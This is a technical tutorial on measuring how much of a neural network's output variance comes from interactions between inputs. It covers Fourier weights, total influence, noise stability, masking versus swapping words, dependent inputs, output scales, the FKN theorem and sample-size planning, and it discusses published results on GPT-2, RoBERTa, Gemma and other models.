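The last column shows where an additive description is weakest. In this example it is weakest for x₂, which takes part in exactly the same interactions as x₁ but has a smaller effect of its own. In sensitivity analysis, an input's influence divided by the variance is called its total Sobol index, so software for computing Sobol indices will produce the same numbers.

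An input can have a large influence and still be useless for predicting the output on its own. In XOR, flipping either switch always changes the label, so both have the maximum influence of 1, but knowing only one switch doesn't help predict the label. Heckel and colleagues measure how informative inputs are by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the output from knowing them. They prove that any informative set of inputs must also be sensitive to flips, and that the converse is false. Influence and mutual information are directly related when each input only ever pushes the label in one direction.

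### The average order and a limit on the interaction share

The total influence is the sum of the influences of all inputs. A set of k inputs contributes its squared coefficient k times to this sum, once for each member, so

total influence = 1 · (weight at order 1) + 2 · (weight at order 2) + 3 · (weight at order 3) + …

Dividing the total influence by the variance turns the weights into shares of the variance, so the result is the average order of the function's variation. In the example, the total influence is 1.73 and the variance is 1.62, so the average order is 1.068.

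An additive function has an average order of exactly 1. Any variance at order 2 raises the average by 1 times its share, variance at order 3 raises it by 2 times its share, and so on. The interaction share can therefore be no larger than the amount by which the average exceeds 1:

interaction share ≤ average order − 1

In the example, the upper limit on the interaction share is 6.8% and the true share is 6.2%. The two would be equal if all the interactions were between pairs, so the gap comes from the three-way term. By the same reasoning, the share at order k and above is at most (average order − 1)/(k − 1). For order 3 in the example, this limit is 3.4% and the true share is 0.6%. With n inputs, an interaction can raise the average order by at most n − 1 times its share, so the interaction share is at least (average order − 1)/(n − 1), which is also 3.4% in the example.

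Exact influences still require the whole table when nothing is known about the function. Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, note that computing them is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The analyst can instead estimate total influence by drawing random combinations, flipping a randomly chosen input in each, and multiplying the average squared half-change in output by n. Each draw takes two runs of the network, and a separate sample of outputs gives the variance.

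The limit is uninformative once the average order reaches 2, since a share can't exceed 100%. Below that, it can still be far too high, because a little variance at a very high order raises the average a lot. Suppose 99% of a function's variance is additive and the remaining 1% comes from the product of all 100 of its inputs. The average order is 1.99, so the limit on the non-additive share is 99%, but the true share is 1%.

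Measurement noise also raises the average order. If each run has an independent error with variance σ², the noise adds σ²/2 to every influence. With 100 inputs and a noise variance of 2% of the signal variance, an additive network would appear to have an average order of almost 2. A high average order can therefore come from pairwise interactions, a small amount of high-order interaction, or noisy measurements.

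Total influence must be divided by the variance to give the average order. Heckel and colleagues give the AND of three switches a total influence of 0.75, against 3 for the XOR of three, and describe AND as tolerant to perturbations, with a spectrum concentrated at low orders. Most of its squared weight is in the constant term, because AND of three outputs the same label on seven of its eight combinations. Its variance is only 0.4375, so its average order is 0.75/0.4375, or about 1.71. With ten switches, AND has a total influence of about 0.02 and an average order of about 5. A rule that rarely applies can therefore have a low total influence even when nearly all its variance is in interactions.

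The calculation also assumes that each input is on half the time. In the general formula from Heckel and colleagues, inputs are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and an input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of the products that contain it, divided by the input's original variance. If an analyst masks each word with probability 10%, each ±1 input has variance 0.36, so an additive score would have a total influence 2.8 times its variance and might seem to consist mostly of interactions. Multiplying each influence by 0.36 before summing corrects this.

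### Changes that need several flips at once

Many explanation methods perturb one input of a single example at a time, so they can miss redundant cues. Occlusion, for example, covers one region of an image and measures the change in the classifier's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that occlusion ignores interactions between regions, and instead splits the variance in the output over many perturbed images into the effects of single regions, pairs and larger groups.

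*Influence Decompositions For Neural Network Attribution* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2021) shows for classifiers in general that perturbing only a few inputs at a time fails to reveal several critical properties of a function. Its framework sorts the influence of inputs by how many must be perturbed together to change the classification, so it can attribute a decision to inputs that affect it only in combination with others.

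Reing and colleagues report that the framework correctly identifies higher-order attributions on synthetic functions. They also report that its attributions differ from those of existing methods on networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The synthetic functions are the stronger evidence, because when two methods disagree on a trained network, we can't tell from the disagreement which one is right.

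The objection applies fully to single flips from one starting point, but less to influence, which averages over starting points. In the OR of two switches, flipping either switch leaves the label unchanged when both are on, but changes it when the other switch is off, so each has an influence of 0.5. Redundancy among many inputs is harder to detect. In the OR of ten switches, a flip changes the label only if the other nine are off, which is true of 1 in 512 combinations. An analyst who tries 100 flips from random starting points has an 82% chance of never seeing the label change.

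Harder and colleagues formally define a closely related idea, the critical set. For a given combination of input values, a set of other inputs is critical for an input x if flipping the whole set leaves the label unchanged, but flipping the set together with x changes it. For OR with both switches on, the smallest critical set for one switch contains only the other switch. When x is off and the other switch is on, x has no critical set.

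Blame measures the importance of an input x by averaging a score over all input combinations. The score shrinks as the smallest critical set grows. A critical set is a set of other inputs whose flipping leaves the label unchanged unless x is flipped too. If the score halves with each extra flip, a switch in a two-input OR has blame 5/8. Half of the combinations count fully because flipping the switch alone changes the label, and the both-on combination counts half because the other switch must be flipped too. If the score is 1 when flipping x alone changes the label and 0 otherwise, blame equals influence.

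The number of flips needed to change a label is a different quantity from Fourier order, and the two can point in opposite directions:

| Function | Fewest flips that change the label | Fourier orders present |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of five switches | 1, from every combination | 5 only |
| Majority of five, with all five on | 3 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Majority of five, with three on | 1 | 1, 3 and 5 |

XOR is as far from additive as a function can be, yet flipping any one input always changes it. The majority label comes from applying a cutoff of three to an additive score, the number of switches that are on. With all five on, it takes three flips to bring the score below the cutoff, even though the score has no interactions. The cutoff creates interactions in the label, but they account for only 30% of its variance.

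The number of flips also depends on the starting combination of inputs, whereas Fourier orders describe the function as a whole. An analyst who wants to know which joint changes would reverse a particular decision should count flips. A large count does not show whether an additive model's error is large or small.

### Noise stability

Instead of flipping one input, an analyst can disturb all of them at once. Start with a random combination x and make a second combination y by keeping each input with probability ρ and redrawing it at random otherwise. Redrawing restores the old value half the time, so each input ends up flipped with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The noise stability of f is the average of the product of the two outputs:

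Stab_ρ(f) = average of f(x) · f(y)

To express this in Fourier weights, note that xᵢyᵢ averages ρ, because the two values are equal when the analyst keeps the input and unrelated when they redraw it. For a product of k inputs, the average is ρᵏ, and products of different sets again average to zero. So

Stab_ρ(f) = sum over all orders k of ρᵏ · (weight at order k)

Noise weakens higher-order effects more. At ρ = 0.5, a single-input effect keeps half of its weight, a pair keeps a quarter, and a product of ten inputs keeps about a thousandth.

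Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by the variance gives the correlation between the two outputs, which is the sum of ρᵏ times the share at order k. For an additive function, this correlation is exactly ρ. Interactions lower it, and the shortfall puts limits on the interaction share from both sides. If c is the correlation, then

1 − c/ρ ≤ interaction share ≤ (1 − c/ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The true share would equal the lower limit if noise wiped out the interactions completely, and the upper limit if every interaction were between two inputs, since those interactions survive noise best. In the three-input example at ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.484, so the share lies between 3.2% and 6.5%.

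| Function | Average order | Upper limit from influence | Range from noise stability, ρ = 0.5 | True interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input example | 1.07 | 6.8% | 3.2–6.5% | 6.2% |
| Ten additive switches, minus 20 when all are on | 1.16 | 15.6% | 3.5–6.9% | 3.9% |
| Majority of three | 1.50 | 50% | 18.8–37.5% | 25% |
| 99% additive, 1% from a product of 100 inputs | 1.99 | 99% | 1.0–2.0% | 1% |
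| AND of ten | 5.00 | none | 88.9–100% | 99% |

Total influence failed in the fourth row because the product of 100 inputs dominates the average order. Under input noise, that product's contribution to the correlation disappears, which lowers the correlation by only the 1% that the product contributes to the variance. Measurement noise also has less effect here. For an additive network, a noise variance of 2% of the signal variance moves the range to roughly 2–4%, regardless of the number of inputs.

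These limits require a precise estimate of the correlation. If the outputs are roughly normal, 10,000 pairs of runs at ρ = 0.5 give the upper limit a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish an interaction share of 5% from 50%, but not from 8%. A smaller ρ narrows the gap between the two limits but requires even more runs.

Total influence describes the limiting case of very little noise. Heckel and colleagues consider flipping each input independently with probability ε. The probability that the label changes is then at most ε times the total influence, and close to that bound when ε is small. For the XOR of ten switches and ε = 1%, the bound is 10% and the actual probability is 9.1%. As ρ approaches 1, the upper bound from noise stability likewise becomes the bound from the average order.

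### Token influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma

Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability to total influence, which they call average sensitivity, as a measure of the simplicity of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. One of their objections to average sensitivity is that it has no natural extension to real-valued inputs. A flip is easy to define for a switch but not for an embedding, the long list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model. Real-valued outputs cause no difficulty, as the three-input example shows, so the objection does not affect a test in which the analyst has already reduced each feature to two values.

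For real-valued inputs, noise stability is defined by mixing normally distributed inputs with fresh random noise. The formula has the same form, with Hermite polynomials in place of products of ±1 inputs. But a Hermite polynomial's order is its total degree, so x₁² contributes at order 2 although it depends on only one input. An additive model, which sums a separate function of each input, can therefore have most of its weight above order 1. The Gaussian version measures smoothness and interaction together, so an analyst testing additivity should use the ±1 version.

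Haris and colleagues' other objection is empirical. By Friedgut's theorem, functions with low average sensitivity must be close to juntas, which are functions of only a few inputs, but the number of inputs allowed grows exponentially with the average sensitivity. To compare the theorem with real models, they fed sequences of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma and measured each token's geometric influence, the average size of the gradient of the output with respect to that token's embedding.

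A few tokens had most of the influence. The paper interprets the theorem as allowing up to 1,024 inputs to each have at least a tenth of the total influence, but it reports only 5 to 10 such tokens. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, and every token had some influence.

The concentration is striking, since five tokens with a tenth each account for half of the total influence. The comparison with 1,024 is much weaker evidence against average sensitivity, because influences add up to the total and so no function can have more than ten inputs with a tenth each. Friedgut's theorem also concerns two-valued functions of two-valued inputs, while the measurements use gradients of real-valued functions. These gradients describe small movements of an embedding, not the replacement of one word by another.

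The measurements also don't show how the influential tokens combine. The sum and the product of five ±1 inputs each give all five inputs equal influence, but the sum is additive and the product is pure interaction. Tokens with little influence matter for the design of a test. If an analyst varies features at those tokens, the output variance will be small and noise will make up more of it.

Haris and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the weight at order 15 and above, again for 256 tokens, with a fourth model, BERT, added:

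| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

Noise stability gives the tighter bound for all four models, by a factor of between 2 and almost 10. The printed lemma mistakenly takes a logarithm to base 1/ρ, which would make the order negative; the base should be ρ. The bounds are relative to the average squared output, including the constant term, so a model whose output has a large mean looks more concentrated than its variance is. They also do not limit the variance at orders 2 to 14, so a model could satisfy every bound in the table with all of its variance in pairs and triples.

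In separate experiments, Haris and colleagues tracked noise stability while training transformers on noisy sparse parity, where the correct label is the XOR of two or three hidden inputs among 10 to 100. Stability fell as a network learned the task, as the formula predicts. A three-input XOR has all its weight at order 3, so its stability at ρ = 0.5 is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for an additive function with the same variance and a mean of zero.

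Rewarding stability during training nevertheless sped up learning. On addition modulo 113, the network generalized after about 3,300 training steps instead of about 4,500. On next-word prediction with the WikiText-2 corpus, the network rewarded for stability reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps and stayed stable, while the ordinary network became less stable. Two networks trained on the same text can therefore respond quite differently to noise, and an interaction share measured on one may not hold for the other.

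## Choosing the inputs, the comparison values and the output scale

The interaction share also depends on four choices the analyst makes before running the network: what counts as one input, which values each input can take, how often each combination occurs, and the scale of the output. Changing any one of them can turn a nearly additive result into a mostly non-additive one.

### What counts as one input

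Language models process text as tokens, so tokens are the smallest available unit. But removing one piece of a word usually leaves a non-word, and two models may split the same text differently. Words and sentences are fewer and easier to interpret. A text of 300 words in 20 sentences has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of words but only about a million combinations of sentences. For images, the usual unit is a patch or segment, because single pixels rarely matter. In a prompt template, the unit is a slot that the analyst fills with one of several text fragments.

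Grouping inputs hides the interactions inside the group. Take the three-input example again and switch two of its inputs together, writing y for their common value:

| Switched together | Resulting function | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 + x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.4x₃ + 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂x₃ | 6.2% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.8 + 1.6y − 0.3x₃ | 0% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 + 1.1x₁ + 0.2y + 0.3x₁y | 6.7% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.5 + 0.6y + 0.7x₂ + 0.3x₂y | 9.6% |

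In the second row, x₁x₂ is always 1, so the pair's interaction becomes part of the constant and the three-way interaction becomes part of x₃'s own effect. The network is the same, but the test no longer includes combinations where x₁ and x₂ differ. Grouping can also raise the interactions' share of the variance. In the last row, the effects of x₁ and x₃ partly cancel when the two inputs change together, which leaves less additive variance.

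The analyst could instead treat x₁ and x₂ as one input with four values. The variance stays at 1.62, but the interaction between x₁ and x₂ now counts as part of that input's own effect, and only the triple remains as an interaction, with a share of 0.6%. The same happens when the inputs are sentences and the analyst varies them by paraphrasing, because one paraphrase may change five words and any interaction among those words counts as a single-input effect. A high order-1 share for sentences is therefore no evidence that the words inside them have additive effects.

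Units can also be too small for an additive description. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to classify poker hands from ten features, the rank and suit of each of five cards. The best sum of ten separate contributions explained 0.3% of the variance in the transformer's output. This is unsurprising, since a pair or a flush depends on whether cards match. An additive model would probably do much better if the number of matching ranks were an input.

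The choice of inputs should depend on how the results will be used. Someone who plans to edit whole sentences needs to measure the interactions between sentences, but a claim about the importance of single words requires a test on words.

### Masking a word or swapping it

Masking replaces a word with a neutral symbol, and deletion removes it. Both compare a word with its absence and work on any text without anyone having to write alternatives. Swapping compares two natural options, such as two wordings of a sentence.

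The comparison value can matter as much as the word itself. Here are invented scores for a two-word review, which extend the "not good" example:

| First word | Second word "good" | Second word masked | Second word "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| masked | 2 | 0 | |
| "very" | 3 | | −3 |

A masking test of "not good" uses the four scores at the top left and gives an interaction share of 26%. A swapping test replaces "not" with "very" and "good" with "bad", uses the four corner scores, and gives 89%. Both results are correct for the same network and the same phrase. In the swapping test, each word reverses the effect of the other, so neither has much effect on average.

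The main problem with masking is that the test inputs look nothing like normal text. If the analyst masks each of 20 words with probability one half, 96% of the combinations have between 6 and 14 words masked, and only about 0.1% have three or fewer. The spectrum then mainly describes how the network responds to text with about half its words missing. If the network gives a sensible score to readable text but a default score once too many words are missing, the change depends on how many words remain. This creates interactions among all the words, regardless of their meaning. Deleting words instead leaves no gaps, but it shifts the later words and can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

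Swapping keeps each word or sentence natural, though some combinations can still clash, such as "she" in one slot and "his own" in the next. However, it measures only the difference between the two options. If "good" and "great" affect the score equally, swapping them doesn't change it, even if removing either word would change it a lot. Swapping close synonyms also produces little variance compared with the measurement noise.

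Masking is the more direct test of a claim about how a network combines the words in a text, even though it produces strange inputs. If the claim is about alternative wordings that people might actually use, the analyst should swap between those wordings instead.

### How often each value occurs

Lengerich and colleagues stress that effects have meaning only relative to a distribution of inputs. They consider weighting inputs uniformly, by their frequencies in the training data, and by a smoothed version of those frequencies. The standard Boolean test uses uniform weights, so most of the weight may fall on combinations that never occur in practice.

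A biased test switches each input on independently with some other probability p. The effect on the spectrum is easy to calculate for AND. With inputs coded 0 and 1,

z₁z₂ = p² + p(z₁ − p) + p(z₂ − p) + (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p)

The four terms are uncorrelated. Each single-input term has variance p³(1 − p) and the interaction term has variance p²(1 − p)², so the interaction share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). For OR, the interaction share is p/(2 − p).

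| Probability that an input is on | Interaction share of AND | Interaction share of OR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% |

Keeping each word with probability 90% produces more natural text, but the analyst then learns mainly about small changes to the original. If the network needs two particular words, removing either one switches the output off, which looks additive. If either word is enough, the output changes only when both are missing, which is an interaction. The bias towards keeping words therefore makes some functions look more additive than others, and there is no general rule for correcting it.

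### Why dependent inputs break the decomposition

In real data, features rarely vary independently. For example, some words tend to appear together and others exclude each other. The variance of the model's output then no longer divides into a separate part for each order of interaction.

Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and let each input be on half the time but with correlation r between them. In the uniform test r is zero, each term has variance 1, and the interaction share is one third. In general, the variance is

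2 + 2r + (1 − r²)

The first part comes from the separate variances of x₁ and x₂. The 2r comes from their correlation, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. The last part is the variance of the product x₁x₂. The interaction share is 9% at r = 0.8 and 47% at r = −0.8, although the function is the same.

Parseval's identity relied on products of different inputs averaging to zero. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that this orthogonality follows from independence and generally fails when inputs are correlated. Dependence also makes influence harder to interpret. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, define influence for any distribution by drawing a combination of inputs and flipping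 one of them. When inputs are dependent, that flip can create a combination that never occurs.

Combinations that never occur in the data cause a more basic problem. Suppose the data contain reviews with only "good", only "not" or neither word, but none with both. An additive model has three parameters, so it fits these three scores exactly and still gets "not good" wrong. Its R² on the data is 100%, and the interaction can't be detected from the data.

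### A decomposition for dependent inputs

The 2025 paper by Ferrere and colleagues replaces each product of inputs with a rescaled version:

ψ_S(x) = x_S / (2ᵏ · p_S(x))

Here k is the number of inputs in S, and p_S(x) is the probability that those inputs take the values they have in x. For uniform inputs, this probability is 1/2ᵏ and the formula reduces to the ordinary product. In the example with r = 0.8, the rescaled product of the pair is 0.56 when the inputs agree and −5 when they differ. The second value is larger in magnitude because the inputs rarely differ.

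Averaging over the distribution multiplies each value by its probability, which cancels the division. Every setting of the inputs in S then counts equally again, so ψ_S is uncorrelated with any function of only some of those inputs. This property, called hierarchical orthogonality, ensures that a pair's term contains nothing that either input could explain alone. Terms for different sets can still be correlated if neither set contains the other, so the coefficients are no longer simple averages, and the analyst has to find them by solving a system of linear equations.

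Under the weaker condition, the order-1 part of the full decomposition can differ from the best additive model when the inputs are dependent. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent switches, let x₃ equal x₁x₂ in 95% of cases, and let the output be x₁x₂. The decomposition assigns all the variance to the pair {1,2}, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone explains any of it. But the additive model 0.9x₃ explains 81% of the variance. To measure the additive model's error, the analyst should fit it directly by least squares on the chosen distribution. The decomposition helps to find which inputs interact.

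Ferrere and colleagues also describe a shorter calculation that keeps only the separate effects and puts everything else into one remainder. That remainder is uncorrelated with every function of a single input, so the separate effects form the best additive model. In the 2026 paper, this model explained 45% of the variance for a random forest trained on Connect-4 positions, 36% for a deep network trained on results of the video game Dota 2, and almost 100% for a mushroom classifier. The mushroom data contain only 8,124 of about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would be additive on the others.

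### Slots with more than two options

When slots vary independently and all options are equally likely, the method requires only averages. An option's effect is the average output with that option minus the overall average. The interaction between two options is the average output with both, minus the overall average and their separate effects. As before, each order's share is the fraction of the variance it accounts for.

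One of the test functions in the 2026 paper by Ferrere and colleagues comes down to the sign of X₁ − 0.5X₂, where both inputs take the values 0, 1 and 2:

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Subtracting 0.33 from the row averages gives effects of −1, 0.33 and 0.67 for X₁. Their variance is 0.519. The effects of X₂, calculated from the column averages, have a variance of 0.074. The total variance is 0.667, which leaves 0.074 for the interaction, or 11% of the total.

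A uniform Boolean test does not work with one-hot encoding, which turns each option into its own yes/no input. A slot with three options would get three inputs and eight combinations, but five of those combinations are impossible because exactly one option must be on. Ferrere and colleagues warn that this encoding leads the analyst to study fictitious interactions among options of the same slot. Lengerich and colleagues describe a general form of effect coding that gives N − 1 columns to a slot with N options. Each column is +1 for its own option, −1 for a common reference option and 0 otherwise. Any two columns of the same slot have a correlation of 0.5, so the analyst must compute the variance of the slot's whole effect instead of adding squared coefficients.

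The 2026 decomposition can handle inputs that have many options and depend on each other. Each building block is the product of the chosen inputs' +1, 0 or −1 values, divided by the probability of the values that occurred. The solution is unique if every combination has a positive probability, and the paper treats an exact solution as feasible up to about 10,000 combinations. When some combinations never occur, several decompositions fit equally well. The algorithm then goes through small sets of inputs first and adds a term only if the earlier ones cannot reproduce it. In the test function above, X₂ had an exact copy, X₃. The method kept X₂ and left out X₃, but a model using X₃ instead would give identical predictions.

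Interactions are also harder to list when each position has many options. Boix-Adsera and Tessler use a template with ten positions, each filled by one of 200 animals. An additive model for this template has 1,991 parameters, and adding all pairwise interactions would require another 1.8 million. The animals in a list must all differ, which makes the positions dependent, but only slightly, because about 80% of independently drawn lists would have no repeats anyway.

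The simplest way to avoid these complications is to draw two options at random for each slot and run the two-valued test, but this makes the response look more additive than it is. Suppose the output is a pure interaction between two slots with many options each. After the draw, only four of its values remain. These are uncorrelated on average, so about two thirds of their variance is at order 1. If single slots instead account for 75% of the variance over all options and pairs for 25%, the interaction share in the two-option test is about 11%, pooled over many draws. A two-option test therefore describes only the chosen options, and its interaction share shouldn't be compared directly with the unexplained variance of a model fitted to all options.

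### Probability, log-odds or label

Suppose a network's log-odds for "yes" are −4, and each of two inputs adds 2. The log-odds are exactly additive, but the same outputs contain an interaction on other scales:

| Output scale | Neither input on | One on | Both on | Interaction | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 14% |
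| Label, 1 if probability is at least 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The interaction in the fifth column is the pair's Möbius coefficient. It is nonzero because a log-odds increase of 2 raises the probability by 10 percentage points from the starting value but by 38 points when the other input is already on.

An output can also be additive in probability but not in log-odds. If two inputs each raise a probability from 50% to 70%, and together raise it to 90%, they don't interact in probability. In log-odds, their interaction is 0.5 and accounts for about 3% of the variance. A claim that a network is additive therefore has to specify the output scale.

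Log-odds, the usual scale for additive surrogates, give a lot of weight to differences between near-certain answers. A change from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as one from 50% to 91%, although only the second would matter to most users. When the analyst estimates probabilities from sampled answers, the log-odds are infinite if one answer never appears. The log-odds between two answers also ignore any other answers. Probability avoids these problems but flattens near 0 and 1, which creates interactions even when an additive score determines the output.

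Published studies often use different output scales. Boix-Adsera and Tessler fit log-odds, while Ferrere and colleagues measure the fit of their decomposition on predicted probabilities for classification tasks. R² values from the two studies aren't comparable unless the analysis is rerun on a common scale.

### Majority votes

Converting a score to a label discards most of the information in the score, and the cutoff itself produces interactions. In the majority vote of three inputs, interactions make up a quarter of the label's variance.

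With more voters, the order-1 share falls slowly. For an odd number n, each input's coefficient is the probability that the other n − 1 votes are tied. Yu (2026), in *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp $\pi/2$ Theorem*, gives the resulting weight:

order-1 weight = n · [C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹]²

| Voters | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
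| Order-1 share | 75.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% | 66.6% | 64.0% | 2/π ≈ 63.7% |

The limit follows because the probability of a tie is close to √(2/(πn)), and n times the square of this value is 2/π. With many voters, interactions therefore account for about 36% of the label's variance, although the score has no interactions.

The same number, 2/π, is also the approximate upper limit on the order-1 weight of any two-valued output that depends only weakly on each input. If the label f is coded as −1 and +1, and its order-1 part Z has standard deviation s, then the order-1 weight s² equals the average of f · Z, which cannot exceed the average of |Z|. If Z is a sum of many small contributions, it is roughly normal, and the average of |Z| is about √(2/π) · s. So s² is at most about √(2/π) · s, and dividing by s and squaring shows that s² is at most about 2/π.

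Yu proves that if θ, the largest absolute value of any order-1 coefficient, is small enough, the order-1 weight is at most 2/π + Cθ², where C is a constant that does not depend on the function. Earlier results had θ in place of θ². Majority has an order-1 weight of about 2/π + θ²/2, so the bound has the right form. The theorem gives no value for C, so an analyst can't use it to calculate an exact ceiling for, say, 20 inputs.

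The squared weight at orders 0 and 1 gives a partial check on whether a label comes from applying a single cutoff to an additive score. If it does, at least half of the label's squared weight is at order 0 (the constant) and order 1. XOR has no weight at either order, so no additive score with a single cutoff can produce it.

### The Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem

A two-valued output can exceed the 2/π limit only if some input has a large effect of its own. Taken to the extreme, this gives the Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2021), in *FKN, first proof, rewritten*, state it for outputs of 0 and 1. Let δ be the Fourier weight at order 2 and above, and let p be the fraction of combinations with output 1. Then at least one of these holds:

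- the output is nearly constant, with p below K′δ or above 1 − K′δ
- the output differs from a single input, or from its negation, on at most a fraction Kδ of the combinations

The constants K and K′ do not depend on the function or the number of inputs. Without interactions, δ is zero, and the theorem reduces to the fact that a two-valued additive function depends on at most one input.

The proof uses the inequality from the previous argument in the other direction. If the output is +1 and −1 equally often and almost all its weight is at order 1, the average of |Z| must be almost as large as the standard deviation of Z. A sum of many small contributions can't satisfy this, because its average absolute value is only about 80% of its standard deviation. One coefficient must therefore be close to 1 or −1. For example, a balanced label with an interaction share of 1% must agree with one input,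 or its negation, on at least 98% of the combinations.

The theorem's first case covers labels that are nearly constant. For example, the AND of ten switches has an interaction share of 99%, but its total variance is tiny, so δ is tiny too. The theorem uses the weight δ, and dividing it by the variance would hide this case.

*FKN Theorem on the biased cube* (2013) extends the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor (FKN) theorem to tests in which each input is on with a probability other than one half. *Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* (2014) extends it to tests in which the number of inputs that are on is fixed, as when an analyst always masks exactly half the words.

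For a test on labels, a very high order-1 share therefore means that one input almost decides the answer, not that many inputs each make a modest additive contribution. The theorem does not apply to scores or log-odds, which can be exactly additive in any number of inputs. An analyst who suspects that a network adds up many small effects should measure the score before the cutoff.

### What a report of the test should state

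With the following details, a reader can interpret an interaction share and repeat the test:

- The unit, the number of inputs, and which smaller features always change together inside one input.
- Both values of each input, or all its options, with a few complete examples drawn at random so that readers can see how natural they are.
- The probability of each value, any dependence between inputs, and any combinations the design rules out.
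- For slots with many options, whether the analyst used all of them or drew two, and how many times they repeated the draw.
- The network and its version, the fixed part of the input, and the exact output: score, probability, log-odds or label. For log-odds, the report should name the two answers and explain how it treats answers that never appear.
- The total variance of the output and an estimate of the measurement noise.
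- The share at each order, or the R² of the additive fit if the orders are unavailable, and whether that R² comes from all combinations, from held-out ones or from the ones used for fitting.
- The number of combinations run, the uncertainty of the shares, and, for several prompts, whether the result is an average of shares or a pooled share.

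## Estimating interaction orders when there are too many inputs to test every combination

Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and twenty have 1,048,576. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter language model on 120 exam questions with different components switched off, which took about 1.7 seconds per combination. At that speed, testing every combination would take 29 minutes for ten inputs, three weeks for twenty and 58 years for thirty.

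A random sample of combinations can replace the full table, but the sample size needed depends on what is being estimated. With 100 inputs, about a thousand runs are enough to estimate the interaction share. Dividing that share among the orders takes tens of thousands of runs, and finding individual high-order interactions is feasible only if a few of them dominate.

### Additive and pairwise regressions

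The simplest procedure is to run the network on random combinations of inputs and fit two regressions to the outputs: an additive one, with a constant and a term for each input, and a pairwise one, which also has a term for every pair. The analyst then compares their R² on held-out combinations. With 100 inputs, the additive regression has 101 parameters and the pairwise regression has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051.

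To separate missing interactions from estimation error, let u be the share of variance that the best possible model of the same form leaves unexplained. With N runs and K parameters, a least-squares fit leaves roughly these shares unexplained:

on new combinations: u · N/(N − K)

on the combinations used in the fit: u · (N − K)/N

Suppose that single inputs account for 75% of a network's variance, pairs for 15% and larger sets for 10%, and that there is no measurement noise. With 100 inputs, the formula gives these held-out values:

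| Runs | Additive R² | Pairwise R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 | more parameters than runs |
| 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With 6,000 runs, the pairwise regression predicts far worse than the additive one, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that pairs don't matter. The pairwise regression starts to predict better only at about 8,400 runs.

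The analyst can correct for this because the unexplained share on the fitted combinations times the unexplained share on new ones equals u². With 10,000 runs, the pairwise regression leaves 5% unexplained on the fitted combinations and 20% on new ones, so u is √(0.05 × 0.20), or 10%. The same calculation gives 25% for the additive regression, so pairs account for the difference, 15%. The correction works for ordinary least squares but not for penalized regressions, which shrink their coefficients.

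The additive regression is enough to estimate the interaction share. With 1,000 runs and roughly normal outputs, the estimate's standard error in this example is about 1.5 percentage points. If the outputs are noisy, u includes the noise variance. Running some combinations twice gives this variance, which is half the average squared difference between the two outputs.

A random sample can still miss an effect that occurs only in rare combinations. The score in the earlier example drops by 20 when ten particular switches are all on. If those ten are among 100 inputs, there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 random runs has all ten on. The network would then look exactly additive, although its interaction share is 3.9%.

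### How many runs the coefficients need

Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, analyse the same random design for laboratory experiments, where each cell receives a random combination of treatments. They prove that giving each treatment with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating the coefficients, whatever the highest interaction order in the model. At other probabilities, the products of inputs are correlated, so their coefficients are harder to separate.

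For a model with K coefficients and noise variance σ², the expected total squared error of the estimated coefficients is at most (2Kσ² + 1)/N once the sample size N is large enough. The proof requires N on the order of K³ ln K. For pairs among 100 inputs, K³ alone is about 129 billion, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing a realistic sample size.

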